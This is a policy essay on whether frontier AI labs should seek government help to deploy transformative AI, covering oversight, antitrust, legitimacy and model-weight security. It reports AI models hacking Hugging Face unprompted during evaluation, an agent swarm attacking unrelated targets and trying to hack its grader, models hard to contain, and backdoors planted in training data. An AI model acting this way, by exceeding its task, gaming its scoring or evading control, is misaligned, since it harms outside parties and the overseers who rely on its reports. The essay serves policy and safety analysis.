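# Government help for a frontier lab deploying transformative AI: the reasons for asking, the forms of help and the agencies to ask

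## The situation in which a lab would ask for help

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The companies most likely to build it first are the frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A lab that gets close to transformative AI has to decide whether and when to deploy it, and who may use it. It may need things that a government has and it lacks, such as secret intelligence about foreign hackers or the legal power to make a competitor wait. Whether the lab should ask a government for help, and what the lab and the public would risk if it did, depend largely on what it asks for.

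### Transformative AI and deployment

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016) defined it as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". He wanted a more inclusive term than "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence", so that a system could lack many human abilities and still qualify if its effects were large enough. According to his colleague Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, most people who met the definition misunderstood it. The usual mistake is to picture something much smaller, such as a chatbot that sells very well.

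*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) quotes Karnofsky but uses a stricter, economic definition, reserving the term for AI that lets unaided machines do every economically valuable task better than people can. The choice of definition affects when a lab would ask for help. A system that automated most scientific research might well set off the kind of transition Karnofsky describes while nurses and plumbers were still at work, so a lab that waited for the economic threshold would ask late. Karnofsky's definition is hard to apply in advance, because nobody can be sure of the effects until they have happened. A lab using it would have to act on a forecast, as would any official it asked for help.

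Deployment means putting a model to real use. A lab can release a model to the public, give it to a few selected outsiders, or give it only to its own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it, and distinguishes this from development, when the tool exists but does not yet do any work. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*), and a company may keep a model internal permanently.

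There are solid reasons to count this as deployment. A model inside the lab often runs with fewer safeguards than the version customers get. Kwon and Casper mention "helpful-only" models, which researchers use because they comply with any request. An internal model may also have far wider permissions than a chatbot on a public website, such as the ability to read and change the company's private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. The same underlying model may therefore be more dangerous when used inside the lab than when offered to the public.

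Labs also use their AI systems internally to develop new ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI generates about 90% of the company's code, and OpenAI has set a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Once AI systems repeatedly build more capable successors, a cycle known as recursive self-improvement, the decisive step towards transformative AI could happen inside a lab, without any outside users.

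The harm can also reach outside the lab. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one was GPT-5.6 Sol and the other a stronger, unreleased model. Hugging Face's chief executive called the episode "very weird and unprecedented" (CBS News, *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI was only evaluating the models, which is arguably a stage before internal deployment as Kwon and Casper use the term.

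The law only partly covers AI models used inside a company. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, address internal use, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither defines key trigger words such as "extensively". A federal bill from the same year provided for enforcement only after a company releases a system externally. According to Pistillo, it is an open question how far the European Union's AI Act applies to models that a company keeps to itself. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that policymakers and the public lack the visibility to measure or govern the risks. A lab that asks for help with an internal model may therefore be telling the government about something the government had no other reliable way to discover.

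### The deployment problem

Karnofsky and Muehlhauser named the lab's predicament the AI deployment problem. A developer has to choose when to create a powerful system and put it to use, and in what way, without knowing how dangerous the system is or how soon rivals will have their own in use. They distinguish this predicament from the alignment problem, the technical task of getting an AI system to behave as its makers intend.

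Karnofsky illustrated this situation in 2022 with a lab that is at least 95% confident it could scale up one of its systems, in three months and at a price it can afford, into a "virtual scientist" able to automate technological progress. The lab is not confident that it could align such a system, and would want at least another year to work on that. It has little idea whether its competitors are close to building one too. It could build the system and hope for the best. It could approach the other labs, if it knew what to show them. It could go to its government, but it would need to know what to ask for and whom to ask. Karnofsky said at the time that he knew of no plausible proposal for what a lab in this position should generally do.

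The lab faces two risks, and reducing one can increase the other. Action risk is the risk that the lab's own deployment causes a catastrophe, most obviously because training has given the system aims that nobody intended. Inaction risk is the risk that somebody else, quite possibly less careful, causes one while the lab holds back. Karnofsky compared the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the runners.

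In principle, a lab should deploy when the risk of inaction is greater than the risk of deploying, but it has to estimate both from poor information. Karnofsky warned that a company can easily persuade itself that its own systems are safer than everyone else's. He also thought that dangerous systems would remain a problem even if a safe one took only about 10% more effort to build, because there could be many developers and some of them might skip the extra effort.

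### Magma and the imaginary agency

Later in 2022, Karnofsky explored the problem through a scenario in which transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like the present one. A major AI company, "Magma", has good reason to think that it can develop transformative AI within a year using a known kind of training, in which people judge the model's work on a wide range of tasks and their judgements shape its behaviour. Magma also expects to have more than six months, but less than two years, before there is much chance of anyone else deploying a comparable system.

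The second character is "IAIA", an imagined International AI Agency named after the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate. It tracks transformative AI projects and acts to censure or shut down the dangerous ones. Karnofsky left its legal form open. It could be a private non-profit that companies let in voluntarily, an agency backed by a treaty, or something in between. Its main asset is its reputation for expertise, which is why governments tend to follow its recommendations. Karnofsky assumed that Magma and IAIA both mean well and trust each other, which he admitted was optimistic.

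Phase 1 lasts as long as nobody has a system that is both transformative and reliably safe. Magma either has not finished its system or does not dare to use it, and its central work is alignment. It also tightens security, both to prevent theft and to contain its own unfinished models. It seeks deals with other companies, including mergers, that would reduce the pressure to race. It produces evidence about the size of the danger and methods for reducing it, both of which developers anywhere can use. IAIA tries to learn the state of every major project, presses companies on safety and security, and shares Magma's findings. Magma and IAIA have to be selective about what they share and with whom, because a demonstration of how dangerous a model is also shows how powerful it is, and may spur on the wrong people.

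In phase 2, Magma can be confident that some of its systems are powerful and safe, but less cautious developers remain a serious threat. Holding these systems back would now waste the protection they offer, so Magma deploys them, partly through governments and partly as ordinary products. The systems find and patch security holes, watch for signs of misaligned AI elsewhere and help align their successors. IAIA can now ask for more. For example, it might require every system above a certain capability to do as well in alignment tests as it would if its developer had used the best available techniques.

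Karnofsky gave several reasons why this might not work. Alignment methods can fail as systems grow stronger. Attack may be so much easier than defence that a few dangerous systems do catastrophic damage even if most systems are safe. Careless developers may also outspend careful ones. He reserved drastic government measures for such cases.

Phase 3 begins once the risk of a world run by misaligned AI has become very low. The remaining danger comes mostly from people, including governments that might use obedient AI to seize power from others. Magma may have to choose which coalition to support, and IAIA, if its mandate goes that far, might broker a settlement between states. Karnofsky expected the borders between phases to be fuzzy. He disliked talk of a day when someone "solves" alignment, since each new level of capability may bring a new alignment problem.

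A company could at least begin much of Magma's phase 1 list alone, but IAIA's list requires access to other people's laboratories and some standing to object to what is found there. IAIA does not exist, and the closest bodies to it are national ones such as the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They focus more on research and testing AI models than on shutting projects down. A real Magma would have to ask national governments to do much of IAIA's work.

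### December 2026

Real companies now resemble Magma in phase 1. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. An unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude had already produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

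Some insiders think the control problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson said Anthropic may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that delays to the early training of a recent model had allowed time for more security.

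The testimony is anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so it is hard to know what share of the staff "many" represents. But in the replies Mills reports, neither company disputes the description of the models, and leading figures at both had publicly called that autumn for limits on the pace of development. Anthropic is also right about internal use. If staff cannot reliably control a model, it does not obviously help to confine it to the company, where it has the widest permissions and the fewest outside observers.

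In Karnofsky's scenario, Magma has a lead of at least six months. With two companies in this position at once, neither can count on such a lead, so their situation is worse than Magma's.

### Help, oversight and control

The word "help" is more useful if it covers only some of the friendly dealings between a lab and a government.

Help gives the lab something it lacks, such as knowledge, protection, money or restraints on its competitors. The lab can refuse it and still decides what happens to the model. Under oversight, officials find out what the lab is doing or set conditions that it cannot waive, but the lab still decides within those conditions. Control moves the decisions to the state. An official decides, for example, whether a training run goes ahead or who may use a model, and the lab carries out the instruction. The distinction depends on whose view prevails when the lab and the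 officials disagree, not on who approached whom first or whether the lab is pleased. A single arrangement can combine elements of all three.

Suppose a lab asks CAISI to test whether an unreleased model can assist with biological weapons, because the lab's own staff are not allowed to see the classified material that a proper test requires. This is help if the lab receives the results and remains free to release the model, however bad they are. If the law bars the release of a model that fails, the test is oversight, even though the lab requested it. Many real tests would fall somewhere between, because officials would know about a bad result. A lab that released the model after they had warned it in private would run a legal and political risk that it did not run before it asked, so the test would bring some oversight whatever the agreement says.

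A lab can also welcome an order to delay a release. Its managers may want to wait but fear their investors; Karnofsky observed that shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for sacrificing profit to avoid a global risk. An order gives the managers an answer to the shareholders. If it also holds back rival labs, it gives them the more valuable assurance that their caution will not just hand the lead to someone else. But the order is more than help, because it still binds the managers if they change their minds. Whether it amounts to oversight or control depends on what ends the delay. An order that lapses when the model passes a stated test is oversight, because the state has set a limit and the lab decides what to do after meeting it. If the order instead runs until an official feels satisfied, the official has taken over the decision, which is control.

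A security contract that places officials on site is harder to classify as help or oversight. If government specialists move into the lab to guard its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow anyone who copies them to run it, their purpose is clearly to help. But they may learn much the same things as inspectors who are there for oversight. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear plants, where such inspectors, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, are on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Regulators struggle with internal deployment mainly because they cannot find out which systems exist or what the company does with them, and having an official on site partly solves this problem.

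Whether government specialists working at a lab are helping it or overseeing it depends on the terms of the contract. They are helping if they keep what they see confidential and the lab can dismiss them. A duty to report to a regulator makes them overseers. If they, rather than the lab, decide which employees may access the model's weights, the state controls access to the model, even though the lab still decides when to release it.

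## The argument that a lab cannot manage deployment alone

The argument for turning to a government has four premises:

1. Deploying the system, or withholding it, puts large risks on people outside the lab.
2. Some of the measures that would reduce those risks need powers that only states have.
3. A government would use those powers competently and in time.
4. The gain from this exceeds the cost of involving the government.

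Premises 1 and 2 are enough to show that the lab cannot manage alone. They do not show that it should ask the government for help, since there is little point in asking for help that would come too late or make the problem worse. A government might also be good at catching foreign spies but bad at judging whether a model is aligned, in which case the lab would have reason to ask for help only with the spies.

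### Risks to people outside the lab

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a small example of a lab putting a risk on outsiders, since a test at one company led to an attack on another. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring its work. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In September, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm with similar aims and greater abilities could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. This forecast could easily be wrong.

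Withholding a system can also harm people outside the lab. Amodei's father died a few years before a cure for his disease arrived. If advanced AI would speed up medical research, each year of delay means that some people will die who could have been saved, without knowing that a lab's decision affected them. Holding back may also let a less careful developer take the lead, which is the inaction risk Karnofsky described.

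Some people, however, expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because their owners had to rebuild the plants and reorganise the work. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a view of this kind, which they call "AI as normal technology". On such a view, hospitals, banks and courts will adopt AI at the speed of their own procedures, society will have time to notice and correct problems, and no single release will matter very much. Some officials are also unconvinced that the danger is large. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, thinks the fear of AI is "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

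The slow-spread view is persuasive about jobs and economic growth, which depend on millions of organisations changing how they work, but much less so about hacking. An attacker does not have to wait for the victim to adopt anything, and one of the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei grants that AI used to look like a mundane technology to anyone who judged it by what it could do at the time, but says that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, changed this by disrupting cybersecurity around the world. So the premise seems sound for systems that can do serious damage directly, but a good deal weaker for systems whose effects depend on customers gradually adopting them.

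### Powers that only states have

A lab can hire excellent security staff, but it cannot lawfully intercept the communications of foreign hackers trying to steal its model weights, as an intelligence agency can. It also cannot pass a law that binds its rivals, exempt itself from the competition law that limits agreements between rivals, negotiate with China on its country's behalf, or give itself a public mandate.

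Amodei's September essay proposes three steps towards pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. A single company can carry out only the first step, in which each lab takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else. In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and will need government support. In the third, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

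Sacks replied within a day. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, and that if they did not want superintelligence, the easiest course was "for you to agree not to build it". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, under which companies answer in court for harm their products cause. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he called safety a basic obligation of the companies in a Bloomberg interview the next day, and complained that they seemed to be bargaining with it.

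Much of this is right. Nobody forces a lab to start a training run. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since pushed back its release schedule and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, which shows that a lab can wait. Amodei himself believes that one company's example can influence the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few had done so, he says, those companies nearly always took more interest in the practice.

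However, he does not think this example is enough. On 30 November, he responded to the suggestion that labs should simply restrain themselves: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The labs had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, in which they agreed to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen note that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws or real enforcement.

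Sacks and Amodei are partly addressing different questions. Sacks is right that a lab may slow down by itself, but Amodei is concerned about what the other labs do meanwhile. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy to work on the character of Anthropic's models, points out in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that some developers profess views on which they would carry on whatever anyone else did. A promise among willing labs to slow down does not restrain such a developer and may even help it catch up.

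Sacks calls the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, and he wants the two firms to agree to hold back without any relief from antitrust law. But an agreement between the two leading firms to delay a product is the sort that worries antitrust lawyers. Each firm can slow down separately without that legal risk, but then it has the most reason to fear that the other will pull ahead. Sacks's suspicion is still reasonable, because companies that wanted a cartel for ordinary commercial reasons would also describe it as a safety measure. In December he also accused large firms of regulatory capture, meaning that they want rules only they can afford to follow.

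Product liability, Sacks's preferred remedy, gives a company a reason to be careful before it releases anything. It works best when the harm is small enough for the company to pay for. A developer liable for a botnet like the one Amodei describes might go bankrupt long before it had compensated everyone, and if it knew this in advance, it would have too little reason to spend money on prevention. Sacks also told Bloomberg that standards for transparency and audits would be a good idea if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies.

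Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, compares plans by the lead time they would leave for safety work. A leading company acting alone would have only its lead over its competitors, which he puts at two to nine months. With the US government's help, it would have one to three years, and with strong international cooperation, about ten. On these figures, a lab that, like Karnofsky's, needs another year to align its system cannot get that year alone.

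A table that Charbel Raphael posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, gives estimates of the risk of AI takeover under different plans. The risk is 45% if only a small team inside a company works on the problem with little support. It falls to 20% if the leading company spends its whole lead on safety, to 13% with the US government's help and to 7% with international cooperation. These are guesses, so the exact numbers are unreliable. They do suggest a point in Sacks's favour, since the largest drop comes from the company's own effort. They also suggest that government help would reduce the risk further than the company could by trying harder.

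Some government services also have private substitutes. For instance, a private evaluator can do much of the work of testing a model. Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, recommends preparing private or foreign alternatives to key US government functions in case the federal government becomes too weak to perform them. But a law that binds a reluctant competitor has no private substitute, and the premise is most secure for powers of that kind.

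### Whether a government would act well and in time

The help a lab can get from the government depends on the staff and computers the government already has. Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) gathers evidence that the US federal government has been slow to adopt AI. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the gap was widening. In surveys, public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies were further behind than the overall figures suggest.

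Vaintrob gives several causes for the gap, most of which are older than AI. Agencies have few technical staff, slow purchasing rules and outdated computer systems. An official who tries something new takes a personal risk and gets little reward if it works. She expects the gap to grow, because technology companies see the best models first and because a constant delay matters more as progress speeds up. If models improve very fast, an agency that is always two years behind may be preparing for a kind of system that no longer matters.

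This evidence dates from April 2025, and some of it is indirect. Job advertisements and surveys of office workers are weak evidence about whether a specialist body such as CAISI can test a frontier model. There were already signs of improvement, as the number of AI uses that civilian agencies disclosed more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. The concentration of contracts in defence also has some benefit for a lab, because the bodies it would ask about foreign hackers are probably among those with the most practice. Civilian agencies, which would write and enforce most of the rules, have had less.

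Legislation is slower still. Amodei writes in his June essay that Congress can take several years to act, and he worried that even the early steps then under way were at least a year behind the technology. He also argues that a government can act too soon. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew quite what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the worst dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures, and called for binding rules only later.

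The main evidence on the other side is that governments regulate some dangerous and complicated technologies well. Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States. The FAA is a fair example of a technically competent public body, but it offers less reassurance that a regulator can learn quickly. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from decades of accident investigations. A regulator of transformative AI may not have that much time, and the accidents may be too harmful for it to learn the same way.

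The government must be willing to help as well as competent. Two days after Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for a slowdown, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). According to 凤凰网, he then phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a public event, and told him that the push for a slowdown was politically motivated. Yet the White House hosted the labs' voluntary accord about two weeks later, so the administration could evidently move fast when the agreement wasn't binding.

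The premise is therefore believable for help that an existing agency can give under existing law, such as a warning about an attack or a test of a model, but doubtful for a new statute that the lab needs within a year.

### What has to be weighed

The benefit to weigh is how much the government's help would reduce risk compared with what the lab would do alone. This is easy to misjudge, because the value of a government test depends on what other testing would happen. Even a clumsy test may be worth having if there would otherwise be no outside test. If a private evaluator has just done the same work, an excellent government test adds little. The lab should also discount the benefit by the chance that the help arrives late or never.

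Asking the government for help also has drawbacks. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei observes that government action can destroy economic value, coerce people who doubt the risks (and may turn out to be right) and worsen the problem it was supposed to solve. Delay would postpone the system's benefits. The lab may have to reveal secrets and give up some control over its decisions, and the public has to consider what officials might do with a powerful system once they know about it. Several of these drawbacks remain even if officials decline to help. For example, the lab cannot take back what it has told them about its model's capabilities.

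### Whether a private company has the standing to decide

The argument so far has been about results. Even if a lab's managers knew better than any official when to deploy, there would still be a question about their right to decide. A surgeon who is correct that a patient needs an operation may not perform it if the patient refuses.

Carlsmith applies this thought to his own employer, Anthropic. He puts the probability that the technology it and similar companies are building destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he holds that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, proposes a similar principle, that one should not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. A lab could in theory meet Saunders's condition by itself with good enough evidence, although he doubts that people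 who have spent years building something can judge its dangers properly. More evidence would not answer Carlsmith's objection, which is to the company having that power at all.

The heads of the leading labs accept at least part of this argument. When the broadcaster Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). Altman (2026) writes in *Our principles* that labs should not be the only ones to make the key decisions about AI, and that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone". He expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety or societal problems well enough before it goes further.

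The statement is notable because it shows a company considering a stop until others are satisfied as well. It is also loosely worded. Altman states an expectation rather than a promise, names no event that would trigger the collaboration, and does not say whose opinion counts if OpenAI thinks a problem is sufficiently solved and a government disagrees. In the same document, OpenAI reserves the right to change the principles, provided it is open about doing so.

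Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication, thinks that arrangements that depend on a company's goodwill cannot work. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. He concentrates on the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf answers that the government requires banks to have those supervisors and backs the requirement with heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that an evaluator who does similar work alongside the company's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs, while an evaluator on the same salary depends on the same funders as the company. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm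 that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

Karpf overstates Amodei's trust in the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had called in June for a government power to block the release of dangerous models, and the September essay asks governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies. Both men think monitoring needs the force of law, but they disagree about how far a company should shape that law. Karpf's warning on this point is hard to dismiss, since a lab will naturally favour rules it already meets.

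The warning also implies that a lab does not gain a mandate by requesting help that it can refuse. If the lab chooses the adviser, sets the terms and may ignore the advice, it is still deciding alone. To answer the objection about standing, it has to accept some oversight that it cannot waive. Car makers put pedestrians at risk without asking each of them, and most people tolerate this partly because legislatures have set limits that the car makers cannot change.

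A lab that asks the US government for permission has a better claim to act than one that asks nobody, but that claim is still incomplete. A catastrophe would also harm people in Lagos and Jakarta, who don't elect the American president. Carlsmith says in a note that ideally no single government or group of governments would be able to impose such a risk either, though he is unsure whether that is feasible.

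Trump's rejection of a slowdown raises a further problem, because a lab that takes democratic authority seriously cannot respect it only when officials favour caution. The conflict here was mild. The administration refused to organise a slowdown but did not forbid one, Sacks expressly told the labs to go ahead with one, and a company does not need a mandate to refrain from a dangerous act. The conflict would be much harder to resolve if the government pressed a lab to deploy a system that its own staff thought unsafe. The lab would then have the authority to impose the risk and a strong reason not to, and I don't think the argument from standing could decide between them by itself.

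### When to ask

A lab's request for government help can come too late to do any good. A lab that waits until a model has escaped its controls or a rival is about to deploy gives the government less time to act than one that asks a year before it expects to have a transformative system.

A lab that asks for help early gives officials time to prepare. Vaintrob points out that even with faster purchasing, agencies would have to train staff, hire and vet specialists, and update sensitive computer systems. These steps don't go much faster when the matter is urgent. An early request also leaves time to correct mistakes. If officials run a poor test on this year's model, they can improve the test before they use it on a transformative one.

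A lab that asks for help early has less evidence and must persuade busy policymakers to act on a forecast. Amodei recalls how hard it was to persuade them while AI still looked like another consumer app. A demonstration strong enough to convince them may also encourage rivals, as Karnofsky warned. And if the forecast is wrong about the form of the danger, the government may spend the year preparing for the wrong danger.

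In a crisis the lab no longer has to persuade powerful people that the danger is real, and measures that were politically impossible may become possible within days. But the government can use only what it already has. When President Kennedy learned in October 1962 that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, he and a small group of advisers had thirteen days, and they worked with existing ships, plans and reconnaissance aircraft. Vaintrob fears that agencies which have put off adopting AI will rush it in an emergency, with less time for testing and security, when the systems are more dangerous and their suppliers have more bargaining power. The lab, too, could hardly negotiate limits on what officials may do with its model while asking them to rescue it.

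Asking early is therefore better for anything that takes a long time to set up. A lab can request security clearances for its staff, agree with a testing body on access and confidentiality, and support legislation that leaves the technical thresholds open to revision. It can wait to make requests that depend on a particular model, such as those about whether to delay its release. Vaintrob also suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts whom the government could borrow at short notice, which would be useful even if the early request persuaded no one.

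It is hard to know when "a year ahead" is. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that policy was at least a year behind, and in September that a catastrophic swarm might be six to twelve months away. If both judgements were right, a lab that first asked for a new law that September was already late.

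## Protecting the model from theft and sabotage

A lab can withhold a dangerous model, or release it only to people who defend computer networks, as long as nobody else has the weights. Anyone who copies the weights needs little more than rented computers to run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent for about 750 words, while GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million to train.

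The thief would also be free of the lab's safeguards. A lab can ban a customer or withdraw a model, but it has no power over a copy on someone else's machines. It also can't rely on the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, because a small amount of further training can remove these refusals and leave the model as capable as before (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, *AI Security Priorities*, 2026). If a less careful developer gets the weights, the lab also loses the lead it meant to use for alignment work.

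Sabotage differs from theft because the lab keeps the model but can no longer trust it. For instance, an intruder could plant examples in the training data that make the finished model leak secrets when triggered, a risk that Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. The lab might then test the model, find nothing wrong and deploy it. RAND's 2024 report dealt only with theft, so meeting its standards does not show that a lab is safe from tampering, although many of the same measures help against both.

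### RAND's five security levels

RAND consulted roughly 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker each level should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multi-factor login, regular software updates |
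| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
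| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage with no outside connection, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

The leading cyber powers can mount SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year. They build their tools once and reuse them, so attacking another target takes little extra effort. They may know of software flaws that nobody else has found, and they can intercept communications, blackmail an employee or get their own candidate hired. RAND's experts judged eight of the 38 attack methods to be probably beyond criminals but within reach of states. A lab has no intelligence service of its own to warn it about such operations, and even several US intelligence agencies have suffered serious breaches.

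In 2024, RAND said that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A lab could in principle keep stored weights on a network with no outside connection, but it also had to serve customers, and the specialised hardware for serving them safely did not exist yet. The lab would also need secure buildings, trustworthy suppliers and thoroughly vetted staff. Governments have far more experience with all three.

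The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. If the second group is right, government help can make a theft slower and more expensive, but the lab should still plan for one.

### Security at the labs in 2026

Part of the 2024 assessment is now out of date. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), proven technology is enough to build an SL5 site for running trained models. The design separates the system into parts and uses one-way data links. Because such a site has fixed software, few connections and restricted entry, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It would be poorly suited to research, where staff constantly change the software.

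The leading labs are well short of this. On 4 December, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two anonymous sources familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below SL3. On either account, the labs can at best keep out criminals, but not skilled hackers working for a state.

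Anthropic's safety roadmap sets a target of July 2027 for broadly strengthening its internal systems. It also describes "moonshot" research into defences against the world's best-resourced attackers, who may target the company "at some point in the future". The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence for the United States, said on 8 December that foreign services were already "actively targeting" AI companies and that it was working with the labs against them (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*).

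Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of these commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. The stricter security standard has become a recommendation for the whole industry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that this recommendation names SL4 and covers insiders, including the chief executive. He thinks Anthropic should be trying very hard to meet at least the standard it says everyone should have to meet. His complaint is fair, but the change also shows that a lab may want better security and still be unwilling to adopt it alone.

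Gekker and colleagues estimate that a lab could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They think SL5 would take at least five years and need active government support. This is compatible with RAND's claim about data centres, because one specialised building is much easier to secure than a whole company.

### What a government can supply

The simplest form of help is a warning. An agency that can read a foreign intelligence service's messages may learn which lab the service is targeting or which software flaw it plans to use. One public warning was a joint advisory issued in September 2026 by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure. It named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, that had sent American models millions of requests and trained their own models on the answers. This technique, called distillation,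 copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. The advisory also described the proxy services, or "transfer stations", that the companies used to get around geographic restrictions.

Before passing on a warning from a secret source, the agency has to remove the details that would expose the source, or find someone at the lab who has a security clearance and a need to know them. In return, the government will want the lab to report break-ins and near misses, which officials can compare with what other companies have seen. Gekker and colleagues list fear of liability, contracts and antitrust law among the obstacles to such reports. They suggest a safe harbour, a legal protection for companies that share security information in good faith.

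The government can also help vet staff. Commercial background checks usually cover criminal records and past jobs. Government investigators also look into debts, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, which may show who is open to bribery or blackmail, and lying to them can be a crime. North Korean operatives have already used stolen identities to get IT jobs at American companies, and a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for the benefit of China.

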